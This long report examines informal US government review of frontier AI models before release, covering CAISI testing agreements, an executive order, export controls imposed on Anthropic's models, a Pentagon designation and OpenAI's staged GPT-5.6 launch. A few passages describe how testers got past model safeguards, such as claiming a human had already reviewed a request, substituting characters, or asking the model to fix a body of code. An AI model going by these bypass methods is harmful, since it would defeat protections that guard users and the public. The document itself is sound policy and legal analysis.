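# Informal Government Review of Frontier AI Models Before Release, and the Administrative Law That Applies to It

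## How the government came to review frontier models before release

In pre-release review of frontier AI models, the US government tests some of the most capable AI systems before their developers make them generally available. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models of its day, so a model at the frontier in 2024 would be well behind it by late 2026. General-purpose means that one model can do many kinds of work. A model that drafts letters and writes software may also find security holes in other people's software, and this last ability was the main reason the government moved toward closer review in 2026.

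No federal statute requires a developer to hand over a model for testing. The practice grew out of commitments that the White House under President Joe Biden secured from leading developers in 2023 to test the safety and security of their systems before public release. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, a memorandum by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden, treats the 2026 policy as partly a continuation of that approach. Two developers signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2024, and three more did so in 2026. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered officials to build a second channel, in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the intelligence agency that handles electronic surveillance, decides which models need attention. Critics on the left and the right have called the result a licensing system that Congress never authorized.

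### The testing center and its agreements

The office that tests models under these agreements is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The department set it up as the U.S. AI Safety Institute after Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023. Trump rescinded that order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office, but the institute stayed open. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), CAISI would focus more on the potential of commercial AI while continuing to evaluate the safety and vulnerabilities of AI systems.

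An order Trump issued on September 29, 2026 replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" throughout the executive branch, according to the Commerce Department's *Super Intelligence* page. CAISI is now formally the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), its third name. It signed its first two agreements with developers as the AI Safety Institute and the next three as CAISI, which was still its name when Trump ordered the second channel in June 2026.

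CAISI is the industry's main government contact for testing. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers, helping industry write voluntary standards, and leading unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, mainly in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. CAISI also examines foreign systems. For example, it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so CAISI needs no permission to test one. But when an American model is unreleased, CAISI sees only what the developer agrees to show.

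Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were the first to agree. Each signed a memorandum of understanding that would give the institute access to its major new models before and after public release. NIST announced the agreements on August 29, 2024, in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart and send the companies feedback on possible safety improvements. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described the memoranda as not legally binding, so a company could break its commitment to share models without breaking the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later pointed out that the agreements made no provision for telling the public about the tests and left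 out some frontier developers.

CAISI narrowed the second gap on May 5, 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. It had meanwhile renegotiated its earlier partnerships to match Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, identified these partnerships as the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026), in the trade publication SecureWorld, concluded that every major American frontier lab now took part. That slightly overstates participation, because Meta appears in neither of the two announcements.

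By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. NIST gave that figure directly after a sentence about testing both before and after release, so it may include both kinds, although people often cite it as a count of pre-release reviews. The number of pre-release evaluations is not public.

Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. They usually train the models they release to the public to refuse dangerous requests, and may add filters that check inputs and outputs. If such a model refuses to write an attack program, the tester learns very little about how well it could write one. Removing the safeguards lets the tester measure that ability directly, which matters because someone who stole the model or got around its refusals could use the same ability. CAISI tests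 the safeguards too. In earlier work on Anthropic's models, SecureWorld reported, evaluators got past the safety mechanisms with simple tricks such as claiming that a human had already reviewed the request or substituting characters in the text. Anthropic then fixed those weaknesses.

Specialists from other agencies may join an evaluation, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group that CAISI convenes. The 2026 agreements also support testing in classified settings. Participating developers entrust the government with an unreleased product, often in its least protected form.

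CAISI does this on a small budget. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That was the maximum, since the statement accompanying Congress's spending bill, which Federal Budget IQ quoted, allotted "up to" $10 million. An Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put the sum at about one-eighth of what Britain spends on its equivalent body. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI could use more money, partly because the experts it needs can easily earn more in the private sector. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has sponsored a bill, H.R. 9363, that would write CAISI into law and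 give it $20 million a year, though he thinks it needs closer to $100 million.

The bill matters for more than money because CAISI has no permanent standing in law, and its leadership and reporting lines have been unsettled. In April 2026 the administration removed a new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Chris Fall, the successor who announced the May agreements, resigned within months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

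### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The second channel began with one model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026 and which can identify security flaws in software. Banks, hospitals and utilities can use it to find and repair their weak points, but attackers can also use it to break in. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, counts the release among the reasons for Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on June 2, 2026. In May he had declined to sign a nearly identical draft that, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), allowed the government 90 days of early access instead of 30.

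Much of the order concerns the government's own cyber defenses. Section 3, whose full text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. It assigned two tasks to three departments: the Treasury; the Department of War (the administration's name for the Department of Defense), acting through the NSA; and the Department of Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They had 60 days, until August 1, to complete both.

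Their first task was to develop a classified process for benchmarking advanced cyber capabilities. A benchmark is a fixed set of tests that lets evaluators compare models on a common scale. The officials also had to set a threshold on that scale, above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model." The Director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (who heads the White House office known as ONCD), the president's science and technology assistant, the Director of CISA and, where appropriate, others from the Department of War. NIST, CAISI's parent, is consulted on the system's design but is not listed among those consulted on designating models. The law firm Ropes & Gray noted that the order gives the decision to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian one, and that developers may be unable to tell in advance whether a model will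 qualify because the criteria are secret. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate."

Only cyber capability counts toward the threshold. A model with dangerous knowledge of biology and ordinary hacking skills would fall outside the order, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order does not name CAISI, and its text does not make clear how its process relates to CAISI's testing.

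The officials' other task was to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered frontier model. If it is, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before the model's planned release to "other trusted partners." Access would be subject to conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and the risk of leaks by insiders. The developer and the government would together choose the trusted partners, which would receive the model early so that they could strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The word "other" suggests that the drafters thought of the government as the first trusted partner. The order does not otherwise define the term, as Just Security, an online journal of national security law, pointed out in its account of the review.

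Under the executive order, the 30-day period of government access runs until a model's release to trusted partners, and the general public gets the model later. Many summaries wrongly describe the 30 days as running until public release, including the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump’s new executive order on AI*, a client alert by the law firm King & Spalding, and *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an annotated copy of the order by the Washington think tank CNAS. Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* correctly describes access going first to the government, then to trusted partners, then to everyone else. Levi and colleagues also expect a narrower release to follow the access period.

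Suppose a developer plans to give a covered model to a group of banks and power companies on October 1. Under the framework, the government could have it from September 1, because its head start over these partners should last at most thirty days. The order sets no date by which the public must get the model, so the developer could release it to everyone on October 2 or keep it among the partners for half a year. The order also does not cover a developer that intends to skip the partner stage and go straight to general release.

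Under paragraph (c), the disclaimer that ends section 3, nothing in the section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. An official who wanted to forbid a release therefore could not cite section 3 as the source of that power. But the disclaimer governs only how section 3 is read. It does not remove powers that agencies hold under other laws, and section 5 expressly preserves those powers. They include the export-control authority that the Commerce Department used in 2026 in a letter to Anthropic.

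The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was final, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It still had not released the framework by September 10, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### What an agency can order, and how

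Administrative law, which governs what federal agencies may do and how they must do it, partly determines whether this system amounts to licensing. Three of its basic rules explain why the government based the review on agreements and invitations.

An agency can give orders only if a statute authorizes it to, because agencies have no general power to act for the public good. The Supreme Court said in a 1986 case about telephone regulation that an agency has no power to act until Congress confers it. Congress has, for example, made it illegal to sell a new drug without the approval of the Food and Drug Administration. No comparable statute exists for AI models. NIST is not a regulator, and neither it nor CAISI can order a company to submit a model or to hold one back. Officials may generally ask a company to cooperate without a statute that covers the request, but the company may refuse.

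Even an agency with statutory authority normally cannot write binding rules in private. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), the agency usually publishes a notice of the proposed rule, invites written public comments, considers them, and publishes the final rule with an explanation of its basis and purpose. Anyone the rule harms can then ask a court to strike it down, for instance because the agency ignored a serious objection. The act has exceptions, including one for military and foreign affairs functions and one for general statements of policy, which are not binding. The NSA's benchmark will not go through these steps, and Ropes & Gray noted that its criteria will escape the public comment typical of federal standard-setting. This is easy to defend on paper because a threshold that triggers only an invitation imposes no duty on anyone, but the defense weakens if companies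 cannot in practice decline the invitation.

An executive order is a directive from the president to officials within the executive branch, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* entry on one of Trump's earlier AI orders. It can change how those officials treat a company, but it cannot by itself oblige the company to do anything. When President Harry Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War, the Supreme Court held in 1952 that the order was invalid because neither an act of Congress nor the Constitution gave the president that power. An order can impose requirements on private companies when it relies on an existing statute. Biden's Executive Order 14110 invoked the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute on industrial mobilization, and told the Commerce Department to require reports from developers of the most powerful models.

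Trump's order of June 2026 cites no particular statute as authority for the review, only the Constitution and the laws of the United States in general. Section 3 imposes duties only on officials, while developers "would be able to" take part, so a developer that ignores the framework doesn't violate the order. A developer that joins gets little legal protection from the order, because section 5 rules out any right enforceable against the government in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days or let its details leak, the developer would have to seek a remedy under a contract or some other law.

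## The legal powers behind a voluntary request

No statute lets the government require a pre-release review, but officials can use powers that Congress granted for other purposes to hurt a developer that turns down a request. Export-control law lets the Commerce Department require a license before a company shares certain technology with foreigners. Procurement law lets the Department of War exclude a supplier from its systems, and the Defense Production Act lets the government direct some private production. In 2026 the administration used export controls and procurement law against Anthropic and threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

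Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, linked the bureau's powers to the voluntary review at a House hearing in July. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler answered that developers who bypass the process in the June order now know that the bureau has "tools" at its disposal to restrict their models.

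### The June 12 letter

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity program. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the US government among the testers who spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

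Researchers at Amazon, which has invested billions in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. According to Gizmodo, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told officials about the research, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At the July hearing, Kessler would not confirm Jassy's role and said the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

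A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a license from the department to give any foreign national access to either model, including people abroad, foreigners living in the United States, and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). Gizmodo reported that Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply.

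The license requirement did not apply to American users, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time. It therefore switched both models off for everyone, three days after Fable 5 became public.

### How serious the jailbreak was

David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a jailbreak (a method of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards) that enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon." The administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. If this account is accurate, the license requirement followed directly from the refusal of an informal request.

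Anthropic described a much smaller problem in its June 12 statement. It said the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, whereas a universal one unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. The company said the flaws the model identified were minor and already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. It warned that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would stop essentially all their new releases.

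Anthropic conceded slightly more on June 30, in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), saying that in one case in the Amazon report the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. When Anthropic ran the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tried produced the same demonstration code, including the older and weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said Fable 5 should still have refused, because the company had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless. By its account, the jailbreak had only got through requests that fell within this safety margin.

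Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down, but its comparison is specific, and officials with access to the Amazon report could check it. When House members pressed Kessler on whether the bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This does not prove that the government was wrong, because strong safeguards can still have a serious flaw. But if models already on the market could do the same work, restricting Fable 5 alone did little to stop attackers. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the same objection, noting that the government had placed no similar controls on GPT-5.5.

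The public evidence therefore favors Anthropic's account of how serious the jailbreak was, but it does not establish whether the company refused a request to fix it.

### How access returned

Lutnick partly eased the restriction on June 26, two weeks after imposing it. In a new letter quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, he found the safeguards adequate for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5. Anthropic no longer needed a license to give that model to the organizations listed in an annex to the letter, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick also wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," but he did not elaborate, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Also on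 June 26, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners.

The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that the decision followed security commitments by the company.

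Anthropic published four of them:

- It would give designated government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with the accompanying safeguards, and would assign technical staff to help with the testing.
- It would quickly notify officials of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share the safeguards it built in response.
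- It would set up teams for joint research and provide a significant amount of computing power.
- It would work toward a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

The company presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of work with the government. It also asked for binding rules that would apply equally to all frontier developers.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It can change them by publishing new rules, or it can send a single company an is-informed letter, which takes effect immediately and tells the company that a specified export now needs a license. The bureau has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations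 Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the letters typically concern particular customers and often precede a public rule, but the breadth of the one sent to Anthropic was unprecedented.

Under the June 12 letter, Anthropic would have needed a license for Fable 5 to correct a line of code for a French engineer working in Chicago on a temporary visa. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines whether the provisions that Lutnick cited support that requirement.

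One of them, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, concerns exports that may serve military intelligence in a defined set of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. France is not on the list. Lutnick applied the requirement to every foreign national and did not explain what military-intelligence use the models would serve. The best defense is probably the risk of diversion, meaning that someone in a friendly country could pass the technology on to a listed country. Lutnick's June 26 letter refers to "diversion risks." But almost anything sent over the internet can be passed on, so if the possibility alone were enough, the list of countries would hardly limit the rule.

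Lutnick also cited 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), the 2018 act's clause on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The clause allows "interim controls" and gives the is-informed letter as an example, so the form of the order fits. But the clause covers technology that the government has already identified as emerging, and the act sets out an interagency process with public notice for doing so. In a June 18 letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether the department had followed that process and, if not, on what basis it could skip it.

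Kessler told the July hearing that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, because an is-informed letter does not require formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export license applications. Kessler's explanation does not cover how Fable 5 came to count as an identified emerging technology.

The hardest problem is the meaning of "export." A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Fable 5's weights stay on servers under Anthropic's control. The French engineer sends a question and receives an answer, and nothing leaves the country. The government therefore needs the "deemed export" rule, under which releasing technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to the foreigner's home country. For example,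 an American company that gives controlled chip designs to a Chinese employee in California has, under this rule, exported them to China.

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, treating an answer from Fable 5 as a release is a considerable stretch. The bureau explained in a 2016 rule that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release because it does not reveal the underlying technology. The bureau has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The engineer in Chicago never sees the model's weights, design or source code.

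The government would probably respond by pointing to distillation, in which someone trains one model on another's answers to an enormous number of questions. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way, so it could hardly deny that the answers carry some of the technology. The essay replies that the deemed-export rule treats ordinary software differently depending on its form. The rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but excludes object code, which computers run, even though an expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from it with much labor. The comparison works well for a single engineer but less well for an organization that sends millions of queries, though a rule against mass querying would not need to cover every foreigner who uses the model.

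Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, was more favorable to the government and called its legal framework "facially plausible." Rozenshtein was no ally of the administration, having filed a brief on Anthropic's side in its dispute with the Pentagon. The article appeared on June 15, a day before the letter became public, so it had to reconstruct the legal theory. It considers what exactly the government might be controlling:

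- **The weights.** They are the technology itself and fit the law best. But users never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only Anthropic's foreign employees.
- **The outputs.** The regulations define "technology" to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, such as equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that helps someone build such a tool could qualify.
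- **Any use of the model.** Here Rozenshtein thinks it far from clear that there is an export at all. The government would have to defend a complete ban as a precaution, on the ground that Anthropic's filters could not reliably hold back the dangerous answers.

The output theory is the government's most promising argument about users, because a user does receive the answer. However, as the Harvard essay points out, Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name, not categories of answers. It also did not identify any controlled item that the models' answers would help someone make. The French engineer's corrected line of code would almost certainly not qualify.

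In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the House thought existing law fell short, since export controls have not traditionally applied to foreign customers of American online software. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt about existing law, and one chamber's vote cannot change what the 2018 act means.

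Anthropic had a possible defense in 15 C.F.R. 734.7, which exempts software that its maker has widely disseminated. But that defense would have been hard to reconcile with the company's best argument, that users never receive the model.

The department might have avoided some of these problems by putting the models on its public control list. The Biden administration created a category for model weights in its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. Economic sanctions are another option, and the Treasury has used them to stop some cloud services to Russia. But the sanctions statute bars controls on "informational materials," which may include a model's answers.

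On balance, the letter had a reasonable legal basis for keeping the weights from foreign employees, provided the government could overcome the problems with the country list and the identification process. It probably exceeded the regulations by requiring a license for ordinary use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later, before any court had ruled on the letter's legality. It is disputed whether courts can review such letters at all.

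### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

Anthropic was already fighting the Department of War over an unrelated request. The military had used Claude under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. Hegseth said the department might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, declare Anthropic essential to national security, and compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no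 company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Formal designations followed in early March.

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of them in different courts. The case in a federal trial court in California concerned 10 U.S.C. 3252, which lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Before excluding a supplier, the secretary must consult procurement officials, notify Congress, and find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

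Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on August 27, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government gave its entire rationale in a four-page memorandum, where it warned of hidden "backdoors." But the undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, partly because of the company's criticism in the press.

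Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it due process, and violated section 3252. The statute did not allow Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. Lin also doubted that officials feared sabotage. Hegseth had just proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security, and on March 4, a day after the formal determination, a senior official wrote to the company that "we are very close here" on the contract. The department could still choose another supplier.

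The other case went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, and on September 25 it ruled 2–1 for the government. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude posed a risk that the act covers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

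The rulings differ partly because the statutes do. The 2018 act defines a supply chain risk as something that "any person" may cause, whereas section 3252 refers to an adversary. The courts also disagreed about the Constitution. The appeals court found that Hegseth had not exceeded any constitutional limit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, while Lin found violations of the First and Fifth Amendments. Neither court is bound by the other. For now, the department may keep Claude out of its supply chain under the 2018 act, but Lin rejected the wider boycott.

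The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic. At oral argument in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas said that it might not work as the government wanted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Both points are true of every frontier model. If opacity and official distrust are enough, the department could exclude any developer it falls out with. The trade association CCIA, in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), objects that the ruling widens the meaning of supply chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, defends the designation in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military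 faces when a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to buy from someone else, which Lin agreed the department could do, but a weaker reason to treat the supplier as a potential saboteur.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse bases this prediction on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had favored the executive branch.

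### What these powers can compel

An export control can keep a model from foreigners, but it cannot make a developer submit the model for testing, and it does not prohibit sales to Americans. If Anthropic had been able to verify which users were citizens or permanent residents, it could have kept Fable 5 running for them, though it would still have lost its foreign customers. A control on weights could also disrupt a model's development before release, because frontier developers employ many foreign researchers. Rozenshtein noted that such a control might lock out the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

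A developer excluded from the Pentagon's supply chain loses military contracts and business with companies that would use its models in military work. It can still sell to the public, and exclusion should matter little to a developer that sells almost nothing to the government. The developers in the voluntary review have more to lose, since several of them compete for defense work. The Department of War also helped design the review, so a developer may have to negotiate over early access with an important customer.

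The Defense Production Act comes closest to giving the government power to compel developers to cooperate. President Biden used it to require reports from developers, and Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude on the military's terms. The administration did not carry out that threat, so the courts have not decided whether the act would allow the government to order a developer to hand over an unreleased model for weeks of testing.

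The government can still obtain through negotiation what it cannot order. For example, no statute allowed it to demand early access to Anthropic's future models, but Anthropic promised to expand that access in the same announcement in which it said the export controls had ended.

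## When a voluntary review works as a license

Critics say the government now licenses frontier models, while the White House says it neither requires nor grants permission to release one. The two sides disagree about some of the facts and about what counts as a license.

### What counts as a license

The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as published by the National Archives, defines "license" broadly to include an agency permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, statutory exemption "or other form of permission." Licensing includes granting, denying or limiting a license and attaching conditions to it. The definition does not depend on whether any law requires the permission. Another provision, 5 U.S.C. 558, sets duties for agencies that receive an application for a license "required by law," and those words would be unnecessary if every license were legally required.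 An informal approval can therefore be a license under the APA, as long as it comes from an agency and actually gives permission.

Under a license, a developer can release a model only if officials agree. Much of what officials do before a release leaves that decision to the developer. If a developer tells CAISI its release date and goes ahead, it has only notified the government. If officials read its plans and suggest stronger filters, and the developer decides which suggestions to adopt, that is consultation. If CAISI measures how well the model can break into computers and sends back the results, that is testing.

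These activities overlap, and testing can gradually turn into licensing without anyone rewriting a document. The August framework might show which of them officials had in mind, but ONCD is withholding all seven pages of it, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). An outsider can still look for four marks in the way a release unfolds:

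1. The developer goes to the government before it releases the model.
2. Officials judge the model against some standard, instead of just receiving information about it.
3. The release waits for their answer.
4. A developer that refuses to ask or to wait can expect to pay for it.

Ordinary testing also has the first two marks, so the combination of the last two matters most. A developer may wait for test results because it wants them, as a home buyer waits for an inspector's report. A company with large federal contracts always has something to lose by annoying officials, even when it owes them nothing. But if a developer waits because it would lose something by going ahead, officials control the release, whether or not a statute authorizes them to. A vague or secret standard makes the review harder for developers to deal with, but the review still works as a license.

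### The release of GPT-5.6

Sol is the most capable of the three models in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 series. Before launch, OpenAI showed officials what the models could do. ONCD and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy then asked the company to release them first to a small set of government-approved partners while the administration worked on its testing framework. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI CEO Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Lutnick on June 24. A person familiar with the talks told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved it.

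The limited preview began on June 26. Accounts differ on how much control the government had over the customer list. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) described a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government," which could mean only that OpenAI notified the government. But Cybersecurity Dive relayed a report by The Information that Altman had told employees the administration would be approving access "customer by customer." Roytburg and Nolan, in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026), reported OpenAI's explanation that it shared names and the government gave feedback, and described the first users as customers the government had approved. Altman had little reason to exaggerate the government's role to his own staff, so approval is the more likely reading. The Stack cited a Bloomberg count of 20 partners with access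 through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock. The full number may be higher, because OpenAI was also offering the models through its own channels.

OpenAI objected in the same announcement, saying it did not want this kind of process to become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and foreign partners. OpenAI said it went along because this was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks." A company free to release the models to everyone that afternoon would not need such a path, so OpenAI evidently thought that refusing would delay or endanger the general release.

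OpenAI also had its own safety reasons for releasing the models in stages. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not build a complete working attack on its own. This kept it below the level that OpenAI's internal rules call critical. OpenAI added that such thresholds cannot capture every way a model may be used, and gave this uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. The government's request still changed the company's plan. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes a public post in which Altman wrote that the preview replaced an open launch the company had been planning.

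CAISI then tested the models further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 8, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given the green light for a broad launch. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope rest entirely with the companies. But OpenAI said it had received a green light from government leadership, according to *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). OpenAI released the models to the general public on July 9, thirteen days after the preview began.

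The first three marks are easy to see. OpenAI brought its plans to the government before launch. Officials judged the model by a standard that the person who spoke to Axios described only roughly, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure models of that caliber had adequate safeguards. Nobody published a measure of either the capability or the safeguards. The broad release came only after officials had finished reviewing the model.

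The evidence for the fourth mark is indirect. No threat against OpenAI has been publicly reported, and Axios reported that the company had been working with officials on the release since before the Anthropic dispute. But the June 12 letter had forced Anthropic's best models off the market only two weeks before the preview, and any competitor would have noticed. Constitutional coercion is a separate question with a stricter test. For a de facto license, it is enough that a sensible company would expect refusal to harm it more than a short delay would.

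The official's statement to Axios is therefore only partly right, because the government seems to have granted permission even though no law required it. For thirteen days in the summer of 2026, OpenAI needed a de facto license to release GPT-5.6.

### What happened to later models

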